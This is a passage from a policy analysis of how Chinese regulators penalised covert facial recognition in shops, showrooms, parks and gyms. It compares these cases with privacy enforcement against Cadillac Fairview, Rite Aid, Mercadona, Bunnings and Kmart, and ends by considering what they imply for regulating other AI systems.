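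Market regulators can fine companies far more heavily under other laws. In April 2026, the national regulator fined seven platforms a combined 3.59 billion yuan for failing to vet food sellers, according to Cheng (2026) in *Seven food platforms penalized 3.6b yuan*. That case concerned food safety and involved some of China's largest internet companies, so a showroom is unlikely to face a fine that large. But it shows that the small fines of 2021 came from limits in consumer law and the choices of local offices, not from a general reluctance to fine businesses.

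### The suppliers

Xpeng blamed its supplier, Ulucu, and said its Shanghai staff had been wrong to use Ulucu's products. According to Monika, Ulucu had collected and analysed the faces, and the data had since been deleted.

The Xuhui regulator fined the buyer of the system, and published accounts of the case mention no penalty for the supplier, Ulucu. The fines in Ningbo and Chongqing and the one against Kohler also fell on the businesses that used the cameras. The prosecutors' inquiry into Ovopark, Kohler's supplier, has no known outcome. A local office may still have fined a supplier without attracting attention.

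Consumer law partly explains the pattern because it regulates businesses that sell to consumers, and a visitor to an Xpeng showroom was not Ulucu's customer. Under the PIPL, a supplier that only follows a shop's instructions has fewer duties than the shop. This also weakened Xpeng's excuse, since Xpeng chose to install the cameras and could have put up a notice whichever supplier it used.

The authorities can punish suppliers that mishandle data. 央视新闻's *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) lists police cases, including one against a Jiangsu company that built and ran a service platform for others. The police penalised the company because it had left security holes open and its staff had downloaded assessment data without permission. They also supervised the destruction of the data it had kept. The case did not concern faces, but similar action against a camera supplier could clear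 the databases of many chains at once.

### Whether the fines deter

The Nanjing agent's figures give a rough idea of what a developer could gain. A face match that voided an agent's better discount was worth 240,000 yuan to the developer, almost as much as each Ningbo fine. A developer that did this to ten buyers would keep 2.4 million yuan, so it would still profit heavily even if it were certain to be fined 250,000 yuan. The average Wuxi fine was less than half the gain from one such match, and the Dadukou fine was about one twenty-fourth of that gain.

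This probably overstates the gain, since some customers would not buy without the discount. Shops also stand to gain much less than developers from each person they identify. But Kohler's fine was only about 2,250 yuan per store, which a few extra sales might cover.

The fine is arguably the smallest part of the punishment for a company caught capturing faces, which may also lose its data, equipment and customers' trust. Xpeng's fine topped the search trends on Weibo, where many users called for tougher action. Gong Zhenhua, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in the South China Morning Post, warned that it was "dangerous" for technology companies to ignore the rules.

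The timing supports this reply. The day after the broadcast, Kohler announced that it was removing its cameras, more than four months before it was fined. By its own account, Xpeng removed its cameras about nine months before news of its fine broke. If these accounts are true, the prospect of exposure or inspection changed both companies' behaviour before they knew what they would pay.

But publicity works only if people know which businesses to blame. The well-known companies fined in 2021 were identified, and reporters found Xpeng's fine in a public business database. The Dadukou report and the CAC's notice did not name the property firms. In September 2026, police also listed a Gansu amusement park without naming it. The park accepted only face scans at its gates and lockers, a requirement much like the entry rule Guo Bing challenged in 2019. Without the developer's name, buyers in Chongqing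 cannot avoid it or find out whether their faces were among the 5,000.

Losing data also hurts some businesses more than others. A property developer that deletes its face files can no longer use them to show that a buyer had visited earlier without an agent. Xpeng could delete 431,623 photos and still keep what it had learned about its visitors' age and sex. Kohler had already used its analysis to design sales policies, which deleting the data would not undo.

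Having to remove equipment may matter more to businesses than a fine. Ximalaya's *Shanghai District Discourages Overusing Facial Recognition Tech* describes how prosecutors in Putuo district urged supermarkets and shopping malls to remove facial recognition cameras. A property developer that removes its cameras can no longer use them to recognize returning buyers, which could cost it far more. But the threat of removal works only if someone checks that the cameras stay down.

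Many encounters with regulators end without a formal penalty. Internet regulators in Changsha held 259 enforcement interviews in 2025 and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. These figures cover all kinds of online violations. A warning may be enough for a business that did not know the law, but a business that has weighed the risks learns that its first meeting with a regulator will probably bring little or no penalty.

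The Chongqing cases show that the practice continued after both the 2021 fines and the PIPL, contrary to Guodong Du's hope. They cannot show whether it became rarer, because the number of penalties also depends on how hard regulators look. The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If a developer gained 2.4 million yuan and had a one-in-ten chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed 24 million yuan for the practice to lose money on average. The PIPL allows a fine of that size in serious cases, but Kohler's fine was about a fiftieth of that.

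## Inspection campaigns and continuing violations

A developer deciding whether to keep its cameras has to guess how likely it is to be inspected. In China, that likelihood depends largely on enforcement campaigns, in which several agencies jointly inspect for and punish one type of violation for a limited time. Campaigns reach far more businesses than lawsuits or television reports do, but it is hard to tell from their published totals how many businesses obey the rules.

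### How a campaign works

The agencies begin a campaign with a joint notice listing the industries and violations they will target. Businesses get time to find and correct their own violations before inspectors visit some of them. The agencies publish a few cases as a warning to others and, at the end, release totals for the whole campaign.

Beijing followed this pattern in 2025 with a campaign against forced face scans in public places. Gong and Wang, in *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*, describe three stages. Venues inspected themselves, then the departments in charge of each industry supervised and inspected them, and finally the internet regulator did spot checks. The campaign covered transport, hotels and tourism, education, culture and sport, logistics, and commerce.

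This order lets a small staff reach many businesses because the venues do much of the work themselves. It also gives offenders advance notice, so a shop can switch off its matching software before anyone visits. Offenders who wait to be caught also face only a modest risk. Gong and Wang report that in the local campaigns of 2025, offline businesses typically received warnings and correction orders, and some had to attend interviews and compliance training.

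### Shanghai's 11,000 venues

Shanghai's 2024 campaign covered about 11,000 venues, including more than 600 supermarkets, 6,300 hotels, 1,200 swimming pools and gyms, and 2,900 public toilets. Under its guidelines, venues in public spaces were in principle not to use facial recognition, and were to remove devices where they could.

It is unclear what, if anything, the 11,000 venues had done wrong. The Shanghai Municipal Government said they had stopped forcing people to scan their faces or otherwise misusing the technology, which implies that all of them had been doing so. *Shanghai Takes Action Against Abuse of Facial Recognition Tech* (Le, 2024) instead reports that they had completed "self-inspection and rectification", which could include a supermarket that checked its equipment and found nothing to correct. The second version seems more likely, since it would be surprising if 2,900 public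 toilets had been misusing face scans.

Hotels make up 57% of the total, and many of them had been scanning faces because the authorities wanted them to. Yicai reported in April 2024 that Hilton, Marriott and other chains had stopped scanning guests with valid identity documents after Shanghai ended its requirement. Caixin's *China Begins to Limit Use of Facial Recognition for Hotel Check-In* (2024) reports that most of the hotels its reporters contacted had received police notices in late March or early April. Hotels in Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou got similar orders.

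Guests still benefited. But a hotel's decision to stop scanning when the police withdraw a requirement is weak evidence of how a property developer would respond to enforcement, because the developer earns money from its cameras and wants to keep them.

The campaign's first fine, over the device in the swimming pool locker room, came in May in Songjiang district. This case, the campaign's best-known, began with complaints from swimmers who could see the device rather than with an inspection. The city called it Shanghai's first case of facial recognition misuse, but that can be true only of cases brought by the internet regulator, because the city's market regulators had fined Kohler and Xpeng in 2021.

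### The national campaign of 2026

On 2 April 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security announced a national campaign on personal information. Sabio (2026) translates the notice in *Announcement by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission*. Its seven parts cover apps, online advertising, education, transport, healthcare, finance and crime, and three of them mention facial recognition. Schools, hospitals and financial firms must not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity where another method would work.

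Shops, sales offices, gyms and amusement parks are not on the list, but the agencies reserved the right to change their priorities. The market regulator, which had fined Kohler, Xpeng and the Ningbo developers, did not sign the notice, although it was one of the four agencies behind the 2025 campaign.

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) lists "unnecessary reliance on facial recognition" among the campaign's targets. Nearly all the results so far concern software. The table's figures come from Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026), MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign* (2026) and, for the separate police drive on network security, 央视新闻. Software development kits (SDKs) are ready-made components that developers build into their apps.

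| Campaign | Apps and network security | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| National campaign, April to August 2026 | Over 20,000 apps and SDKs reviewed, 4,000 told to make corrections, 1,100 publicly named, 400 penalised | No separate total |
| Police network security drive, results published September 2026 | Over 7,900 rounds of checks, 38,000 security problems corrected, 652 apps publicly named, 38,000 administrative cases | No separate total, one case among ten published examples |

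Officials in the national campaign also told more than 1,000 companies and institutions to correct faults such as undisclosed data collection for advertising. They carried out risk assessments in education, transport, healthcare and finance, but did not say how many. Any checks on face scanning would presumably have been part of these assessments.

These totals do not measure action against facial recognition. The police cases include a router that malware had taken over and a text message system that criminals used to send 140,000 gambling messages.

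### The amusement park in Gansu

Only one of the police's ten examples involves facial recognition. Local police found in July 2026, during a special inspection on personal information, that the Gansu amusement park whose gates and lockers accepted only faces was violating the law. The park had not given customers the legally required information about the collection. It had no specific purpose or sufficient need for the data and had not taken security measures. The police penalised the park and supervised the destruction of the facial data it had kept without authority.

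Hangzhou Safari Park had been somewhat more open in 2019, with its text messages and notice to buyers, and the courts accepted faster entry as a reason for face scans. The Gansu park could have given the same reason, since its gates presumably saved time too, but the police found no sufficient need. The police did not publish their reasoning, so their finding suggests a stricter standard but does not set a precedent that other parks must follow.

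The remedy in Gansu was broader than Guo Bing's and came sooner. He got his own data deleted after 529 days of litigation. In Gansu nobody had to sue, and the order covered other customers' faces as well. The police had found the violation, punished it and published the case by 17 September, at most 78 days after the inspection. It is unknown how long the park had been scanning faces before July, what type of penalty the police imposed, or whether customers can now get in another way.

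The case also leaves open whether the rule requiring an alternative to face scans covers one-to-many systems, which the park's lockers may have used. The police faulted the park on notice, purpose, necessity and security, so they could punish it without deciding that question.

### Parks and gyms that still required faces

A visitor surnamed Wu complained through a platform run by a provincial data protection association that Changlu, a resort in Shunde, Guangdong province, would not activate her annual pass without a face scan. Southern Metropolis Daily's *顺德长鹿回应南都报道* (2026) reports that staff told one of the newspaper's researchers, who visited the resort, that no one could get a pass without registering their face. Customers upgrading to a monthly pass also had to register, or the pass would last one day.

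Changlu changed the rule only after the newspaper published its findings, by which time the 2025 Measures had been in force for 14 months. From 10 August 2026, passholders could also enter with an identity card, or with a physical pass that staff check against an identity card. The latter is essentially what Lao Dongyan had said the Hangzhou park could have used. Changlu also offered refunds on unactivated passes.

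Another complaint led the newspaper to gyms in Guangzhou. At a branch of 24/7 Fitness, staff could open the door by hand between 11:00 and 21:00, but at other times members had to scan their faces. 517Free Gym described a similar policy. Southern Metropolis Daily's *无人值守不刷脸难入场？* (2026) also names three competitors whose members could enter at any hour with a QR code or a changing password, which makes it hard to argue that an unstaffed gym needs facial recognition. In Chongqing's Bishan district, the internet regulator summoned five gyms over improper consent procedures and weak protection of members' data.

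Two of the five gym chains named in the article pressed members to use face scans. This is a poor guide to how common the practice is in Chinese gyms, because the investigation started from a complaint about one of the two and the newspaper did not choose the others at random.

### Photo machines and visitor videos

In October 2026 CCTV reported on AI photo machines, a newer way of collecting faces. The machines stand in malls and scenic areas and turn a visitor's picture into a souvenir, such as a mock newspaper or a fridge magnet. A reporter found them on sale online for 18,000 to 30,000 yuan each, then posed as a scenic area operator to question manufacturers. The manufacturers said the machines generally had no step for asking users' consent and stored the pictures automatically. A salesperson at another company said whoever managed its machines could download the photos in bulk.

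One such machine stood in a Shanghai park and offered couples a free picture with their "future baby". A volunteer reported it to prosecutors in Huangpu district. According to 华龙网's *景区商场AI拍照机暗藏哪些安全风险？* (2026), which carries the CCTV report, the prosecutors' technicians found more than 10,000 photos on it, some showing the faces of passers-by. The operator's terms allowed permanent storage and reuse, and users had to accept all the terms together.

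The prosecutors negotiated a settlement instead of going to court. The operator agreed to delete the data, rewrite its privacy policy and let users close their accounts. Li Huaisheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV that a souvenir photo cannot meet the public security condition for such equipment in public places. On that reading, the machine should have been removed, but the settlement, as CCTV describes it, only changed how it worked.

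A service in Gankeng, an old town and tourist site in Shenzhen, came much closer to covert face capture than the imaginary-baby pictures, which do not require software to recognise anyone. 陈 (2026) reports in *甘坑古镇AI视频付费项目引发争议，已被紧急叫停* that visitors scanned a code, submitted their face and paid 30 yuan for a video of their own walk around the site. To make the video, the system has to find the customer among everyone the cameras filmed, so it probably analyses the faces of people who never bought anything.

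The operator paused the service on 21 July after complaints. It said it had put up signs, only the customer could see a video, and the system deleted the footage within three days. The district's culture and tourism bureau added that the cameras belonged to a private partner and had no connection to the site's public security system. This answered the complaint that the town was selling security footage, but it also weakened any claim that the cameras were there for public security. A journalist who visited the next day saw many cameras and could not tell who owned which.

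A person familiar with the project told Chen that many scenic areas in China already used the same technology. If so, Gankeng differed from them mainly in drawing complaints.

### The filing register

Regulators could target inspection campaigns more easily if they knew who held large collections of facial data. Article 15 of the 2025 Measures is meant to provide that information by requiring those who hold facial data on at least 100,000 people to file. According to Gong and Wang, those already above the threshold before 1 June 2025 had until 14 July to do so.

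The filing rules make the register somewhat harder to evade. *Practical Guidelines for Facial Recognition Filing in China* (郭 and 郭, 2025) advises that a company must add up the people in all its systems, from customer payments to staff clocking in, and count each person once, so a chain cannot stay below the threshold just by treating each system separately. A parent company can file for its whole group. In September 2025 it was still uncertain whether a supplier that only stores faces for its clients must file, and the two lawyers recommended asking the local regulator.

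No total for these filings appears to be public, nor any count of companies that missed the deadline. The CAC does publish filing totals for generative AI. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed their filings, as 央视网's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports, and local offices had registered another 955 applications. Compiling a comparable figure for facial recognition would take the CAC little work, since companies file through its online system.

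Even a complete register would have missed several of the recent cases. The Chongqing property company had about 5,000 pieces of facial data and the Shanghai photo machine about 10,000 pictures, both far below the threshold even if every record showed a different person. Kohler, with 2.2 million pieces of data in 2021, would probably have had to file. The register is better suited to large chains and payment services than to single sales offices, where each face can be worth far more.

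### Why the counts give no violation rate

Shanghai's figure of 11,000 venues may count those that broke the rules, but the city did not publish how many it examined, so the violation rate cannot be calculated. If officials found 11,000 offenders, the rate would be 92% if they had examined 12,000 venues and 11% if they had examined 100,000. The 11,000 could also be all the venues that completed a self-check, in which case the number of offenders could be anywhere from a few to all 11,000.

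Officials told about 4,000 of the more than 20,000 apps they checked, or roughly 20%, to make corrections. This is not the rate for Chinese apps in general unless officials picked the 20,000 at random, and a sensible regulator with limited time would start with popular or suspicious apps. The police totals are even less useful for estimating a violation rate. Police reported 38,000 cases and 7,900 rounds of checks, or nearly five cases per round, so either one round covered several organisations or many cases began some other way.

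The people doing the counting also have a stake in the result. An agency that announces a campaign wants to report that it worked, and a venue that inspects itself has reason to report that it complied. Their numbers may be accurate, but nobody can tell unless an outsider can repeat the checks.

No independent audit or random field survey of Chinese venues seems to exist. The newspaper's visits come closest, but they are better evidence of whether a particular venue complies than of how many venues do.

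Chinese officials already use random sampling in inspections. Beijing's 2025 consumer services campaign covered more than 50,000 businesses and included remote tests of 197 randomly selected apps. The tests found 388 problems, about two per app, though the average does not show how many apps had none. Shanghai Municipal People's Government (2024) also told its departments to make more use of market inspections in which they select both the inspectors and the targets at random and publish the results promptly.

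Suppose Shanghai inspected 400 randomly chosen shops for face capture without warning. If 60 failed, the estimated violation rate would be 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The 2024 count covered 11,000 venues, so this would take less than 4% as many visits. A second random sample six months later would show whether the rate had changed.

### Whether compliance lasts

The usual complaint about inspection campaigns is that businesses comply while officials are watching and then return to their old practices. This is easy with facial recognition, because a shop can leave its cameras in place and later turn the software back on. Shanghai's authorities seem to have worried about this, since Gong and Wang describe the city's 2025 consumer campaign as aimed at "preventing the resurgence" of bad practices. That June, 11 city bodies issued another document against compulsory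 face scans, according to MLex's *Chinese agencies set new caps on facial recognition use* (2025).

Neither step proves that venues had relapsed. An inspector would have to return to a venue that had passed and find a violation to show that. Officials may have been acting as a precaution, and none of the consumer campaign's eight listed priorities was specific to facial recognition. The later cases do not prove a relapse either, because there is no sign that the Gansu park or the Changlu resort had ever offered an alternative and then withdrawn it. They are better evidence that earlier campaigns had missed businesses than that businesses had complied only briefly.

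Others think inspection is becoming routine, which would weaken the complaint, since a shop gains little by waiting for a campaign to end if another follows. Jiang (2026), in *Govt trains its guns on illegal data collection*, calls the April campaign "an annual special campaign", and the agencies had launched a similar one in March 2025. China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) likewise describes the 2026 campaign as standardised enforcement of existing law, not a sudden escalation. Law firms and business advisers have some interest in this view, because companies that expect regular inspections buy more advice. But the Gansu park and Bishan gym cases support it, because local authorities acted against both in 2026 even though the national notice did not mention parks or gyms.

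Annual campaigns do not guarantee that inspectors visit a given shop every year. In 2025 many regions targeted facial recognition in public places and offline shopping, and Hunan's campaign included property companies that collected facial data without permission. The 2026 national notice shifted the emphasis to schools, hospitals and finance. A property developer's risk of inspection may therefore have fallen even as enforcement overall became more regular.

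Routine inspection is most advanced for apps, partly because officials can test them from a desk. The agencies reviewed more than 20,000 apps and SDKs in under five months. To check a showroom, an inspector has to visit, find out which cameras feed the recognition software and examine what the database has stored.

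## How regulators in other countries handled the same practice

Canadian investigators checked the database of Cadillac Fairview, a company that owned shopping malls. In July 2018, someone posted a photo on Reddit of a directory screen at the company's Chinook Centre in Calgary. The screen showed lines of code that included "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". After news reports about the photo, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia began investigating the company.

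### Face templates from mall directories

Cadillac Fairview fitted cameras behind the glass of its touch-screen maps and used them to analyse visitors' faces in 12 malls from 31 May to 31 July 2018. It told the commissioners that the software estimated visitors' age and sex and kept only those estimates. It also submitted a report by an engineering professor, who agreed that the results were anonymous. But the professor had worked from parts of the code and some correspondence, and the report mentioned FaceNet, a program for recognising faces.

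The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) describes how investigators copied records from a directory. They then obtained the database that the supplier, Mappedin, had kept for Cadillac Fairview. The database held 5,061,324 face templates, each stored with the time, the camera and the estimated age and sex. Mappedin could not explain why it had collected them, because the programmer responsible had left.

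Warburton (2020) reported that the company had collected the data of 5 million people, but investigators said the templates came from an unknown number of people. The software gave visitors a new number each time they left the camera's view and came back, so one person could account for several templates.

The commissioners found no sign that anyone had used the templates to identify visitors. They still classed the templates as sensitive personal information, for which the company needed express consent. Stickers on the mall doors mentioned video recording only for "safety and security". The 5,000-word privacy policy mentioned cameras and demographics about 2,300 words in.

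The Cadillac Fairview case resembles Xpeng's more than Kohler's. As with Xpeng, wanting only visitor statistics did not excuse the company. Canadian regulators held Cadillac Fairview responsible and expressly drew no conclusion about Mappedin's duties.

The commissioners recommended that Cadillac Fairview get opt-in consent or stop, and that it delete the templates. The company had already switched the software off, and it deleted everything it did not need for legal purposes. Warburton reported no financial penalty. Cadillac Fairview continued to reject the findings and refused to promise to seek opt-in consent if it started again.

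### Watchlists in American and Spanish shops

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, according to Chain Store Age. On 19 December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, sued the company and announced a settlement. The FTC (2023) said that Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores without reasonable safeguards, and that it had wrongly marked customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters.

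The FTC's case against Rite Aid had a different legal basis from the cases in China and Canada. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* explains that the agency relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act and on an earlier settlement that it said Rite Aid had broken. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) describes the claim as an unfair practice claim based on false matches. The case was therefore mainly about what happened to people the software misidentified. The FTC might have found it harder to pursue a shop on that ground if the shop had secretly recorded everyone but accused nobody.

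The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company later resumes, it must post clear notices and delete biometric data within five years. The FTC also required outside assessments of Rite Aid's data security and a yearly certificate from its chief executive. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology about three years earlier and was going through bankruptcy, so the ban had little immediate effect. But it did rule out a quiet restart, which the Canadian commissioners had failed to do in their own case.

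On 1 July 2020, the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona announced that cameras in its shops would detect people whom a court had ordered to stay away from a shop or its staff. The Spanish data protection agency, AEPD, had already voiced reservations about the project, and after the news reports it opened an inquiry on its own initiative (Noudiari's *Protección de Datos investiga a Mercadona por su sistema de detección facial*).

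The National Law Review's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR* reports that Mercadona had the system in 48 shops and was fined on 27 July 2021. That was one day after the Shanghai regulator's decision on Kohler. MLex's *Mercadona pays EUR2.52 million fine for breaching GDPR in Spain* (2021) reports that the fine was originally 3.15 million euros and fell to 2.52 million with the standard reduction for paying voluntarily. At the exchange rate of the time, about 7.7 yuan to the euro, Mercadona paid about 19 million yuan, nearly 40 times Kohler's fine, for less than a quarter as many shops.

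The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Mercadona claimed the public-interest exception, arguing that it was helping to enforce court orders. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer (2022), in *Límites y garantías constitucionales frente a la identificación biométrica*, point out that a criminal court in Barcelona had refused to authorise the system and that a higher court had dismissed Mercadona's appeal. In their view, a private company cannot claim to act in the public interest unless a law specifically gives it that role.

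They also partly blame the AEPD. The agency had long told private businesses that ordinary security cameras served a public interest. They call this position aberrant, because a shop guarding its stock is protecting its own interests, and think it may have led Mercadona's lawyers to choose the wrong argument.

### Two Australian retailers

In 2022 the consumer group CHOICE revealed that the hardware chain Bunnings, the discount store Kmart and the electronics retailer The Good Guys were using facial recognition. All three then stopped, according to ABC News' *Ruling Made in Bunnings' Three-Year Fight to Use AI for Facial Recognition* (2026).

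Bunnings compared the face of everyone who came in against a list of repeat offenders and, within milliseconds, deleted the faces that did not match. Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* says it did this in 63 stores between November 2018 and November 2021, though the regulator counts 62. On 29 October 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. Bunnings took the decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that can replace a regulator's decision with its own.

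In early February 2026, the tribunal overturned the most important finding. InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reported the ruling on 9 February, although the regulator's later guidance dates it to March. Australian law normally requires consent for biometric data, except in a "permitted general situation". The tribunal held that Bunnings met this exception because it faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders in very large stores that sell axes and drills, and because it kept very little data.

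The tribunal found that Bunnings could scan faces without consent for this purpose, but it upheld other findings against the company. *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), lists them: Bunnings had not properly told customers about the system, it lacked adequate policies, and the law applies even to data held for milliseconds. On the day of the ruling, the OAIC noted that the tribunal also said Bunnings should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment.

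Kmart had a weaker reason for scanning faces. It wanted to catch people making fraudulent returns, so it scanned everyone who entered 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022. This may have affected hundreds of thousands of customers (iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*). Kind ruled against Kmart on 26 August 2025. According to OAIC's *Kmart's use of facial recognition to tackle refund fraud unlawful*, the main reasons were that the fraud was small compared with Kmart's total operations and profits, the system had limited effect, and it intruded on every visitor's privacy.

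Kind ordered Kmart to publish an apology. OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025) also required the company to keep the data for a further year and a day and then destroy it. According to CHOICE's *Kmart’s facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*, the regulator sought no fine from either company. Kmart's case is now before the tribunal too, with hearings due in early 2027.

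### The cases side by side

The times below start when the practice became known and end at the regulator's first decision. For the Australian cases, they start in July 2022, when the regulator began investigating Kmart.

| Case and purpose | Scale | How it came to light | Time to first decision | Legal basis | Remedy | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler, China (marketing) | 222 stores, 2.2 million face records | Undercover television report | 133 days | Consumer law (inferred) | Fine of 500,000 yuan | Court action possible, no known challenge |
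| Xpeng, China (visitor statistics) | 7 showrooms, 431,623 photos | Regulator's inspection | Up to 9 months | Consumer law | Fine of 100,000 yuan | Court action possible, no known challenge |
| Cadillac Fairview, Canada (visitor statistics) | 12 malls, 5,061,324 face templates | Photo on Reddit | About 27 months | Federal and provincial privacy laws | Recommendations, no fine | No order to appeal against |
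| Rite Aid, United States (theft) | Hundreds of stores | Unknown | Unknown, but about 3 to 4 years after use ended | Ban on unfair practices, earlier settlement | Five-year ban | Federal court, but the company settled |
| Mercadona, Spain (banned offenders) | 48 shops | Company's own announcement | 391 days | GDPR | Fine of 2.52 million euros | Courts, but the company paid |
| Bunnings, Australia (theft and violence) | 62 or 63 stores, hundreds of thousands of people | Consumer group | At least 27 months | Privacy Act | Finding of breach, no fine | Tribunal partly overturned it 15 months later |
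| Kmart, Australia (refund fraud) | 28 stores, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people | Consumer group | About 37 months | Privacy Act | Apology and deletion, no fine | Tribunal hearings due in early 2027 |

These seven cases show what particular regulators did and how long they took, but not how a typical case goes in any of these countries. The table omits shops whose hidden cameras were never discovered and inquiries with no known outcome, such as the one into the camera supplier Ovopark. Including that inquiry would make China's times look much worse.

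Of the five foreign firms, only Cadillac Fairview used faces for marketing or statistics, as the two Chinese companies did. The other four were looking for offenders. Among those four, the outcome could depend more on the law than on the facts. Mercadona and Bunnings both searched their customers' faces for known troublemakers, but Mercadona paid a large fine, while an Australian tribunal said Bunnings was entitled to do it.

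The Canadian, Spanish and Australian cases all involved companies that captured the faces of people they had no interest in. All three ended with the finding that scanning a face counts as handling personal data, even if the scan lasts a second or less.

### Whether China acts faster

On these figures, China acted faster than the foreign regulators. It fined Kohler in about a third of the time Spain needed for the Mercadona case and a sixth of the time Canada needed for the Cadillac Fairview case. Xpeng's case may have taken nine months, which is much closer to Mercadona's thirteen but still shorter than any foreign case with known dates.

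The Shanghai regulator was quick partly because it did less work. The Canadian commissioners had to deal with an objection to their jurisdiction, the professor's report and a separate question about tracking phones through the malls' wifi, and they gave the company a preliminary report to answer before publishing the final one. But the Shanghai regulator still established how many stores and face records were involved and that Kohler's denial was wrong, the facts that matter most to a customer.

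China's advantage is smaller when measured by how soon the scanning stopped. Kohler said the day after the broadcast that it was taking its cameras down. Cadillac Fairview switched its software off in the same month as the Reddit photo, and Kmart stopped when the Australian regulator began investigating, three years before the ruling against it. Mercadona, which had announced its system and thought it lawful, ran it for several months. Publicity and the start of an inquiry seem to be the main reasons companies stop scanning, both in China and abroad, and the formal decision comes too late to have much further effect.

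Other parts of China's response were also slow. Guo Bing's lawsuit took longer than the whole Mercadona case, and the national rules on facial recognition took four years. China was unusually fast only in fining a company that state television had just shown nationwide.

Slower regulators were not consistently harsher or more lenient. Canada and Australia took longer than China to act and imposed no fines, while Spain also took longer but was far harsher than China.

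### Whether independent review makes the rules clearer

Companies fined in China can sue the regulator under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. Neither Kohler nor Xpeng is known to have sued, and their fines were so small that a lawsuit would hardly have been worth the legal fees and extra publicity.

Companies abroad did not always use the independent review available to them. Mercadona paid its fine at a discount, while the airport operator Aena (2025) said it would go to court to challenge its AEPD fine over biometric boarding. Rite Aid settled, so no judge tested the FTC's allegations. Bunnings is the only one of the five foreign cases in which an independent body has reviewed the regulator's finding and ruled on it.

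The Bunnings ruling established that Australian retailers can be justified in scanning faces without consent to fight serious crime, that they must still tell customers, and that the law applies even if they delete the scans immediately. The OAIC rewrote its guidance to match the ruling (OAIC, *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*). By contrast, China's 2026 notice about the Chongqing property company left open whether the company's cameras would have been legal with proper disclosure and consent.

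The scope of the exception is much less clear. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* says the tribunal kept the commissioner's method of assessment and set a high bar, but that its decision depended closely on Bunnings' own circumstances. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* warns that the decision could lead to much wider use. A pharmacy that has a shoplifting problem but doesn't sell potential weapons such as axes could find support in either reading. Kmart's hearing may help, since its case concerns refund fraud rather than violence against staff, but it comes at least a year and a half after the commissioner's decision.

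A regulator can also make rules clear without a tribunal. No outside body had reviewed the Canadian report, but it is clear because it explains what the software did, which arguments the company made and why each failed. A Chinese regulator could publish equally full reasons without losing much speed. Outside review adds the chance to correct the regulator. If Bunnings had been unable to appeal, Kind's stricter reading would have stood, and Australian shoppers would have more protection from such scans than they do now.

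Review adds delay, but it accounted for a minority of the time in the Australian case. The Bunnings ruling came at least 42 months after the inquiries began. The regulator's own investigation took at least 27 of those months, and the review took 15. Canada took about as long as that investigation, with no review. An appeal can also take less than 15 months. Gu's appeal in Tianjin took 100 days, although it concerned one resident's civil claim rather than a regulator's case against a national chain.

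A slow appeal does customers more harm if the company keeps scanning their faces in the meantime. Kmart switched its system off in 2022, so its customers lose little if the tribunal takes until 2027. A company that kept scanning during its appeal would have a strong incentive to prolong it.

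## What the record implies for regulating other AI systems

Shanghai's market regulator fined Kohler in about a third of the time Spain took to fine Mercadona. Whether Chinese regulators would act as quickly against a chatbot or an AI laboratory depends on why they acted against shop cameras, and scholars of Chinese technology policy give different explanations for that.

### Narrow rules and repeated revision

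Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls the Chinese approach "vertical and iterative" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). A vertical rule covers one group of applications, whereas the European Union's AI Act tries to cover all of them. The approach is iterative because officials who find gaps in a rule issue another one to fill them.

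On 25 November 2022, the CAC and two other agencies finished rules on "deep synthesis", meaning pictures, sound and text that AI has generated or altered. ChatGPT came out five days later. The CAC decided its new rules were inadequate, and by April 2023 had drafted another set for generative AI that covered almost the same systems.

Officials also acquire tools and expertise as they regulate. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms created a registry in which developers disclose their training data and assess their own security, and later rules reused it. CAC staff reportedly understood little of the technology when they first met companies to discuss these filings. Sheehan thinks such meetings are awkward but probably necessary. He writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that Xi Jinping and other leaders sometimes set priorities but have not been the main people shaping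 the rules.

Parts of the facial recognition story fit this account well. The filing system for large face databases resembles the algorithm registry. Local orders also came before national rules, much as they did with face-swap videos. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that, in that case, regulators took stopgap measures against particular applications between 2017 and 2020 while experts studied longer-term options. Nanjing's order to remove cameras from sales offices was a similar stopgap.

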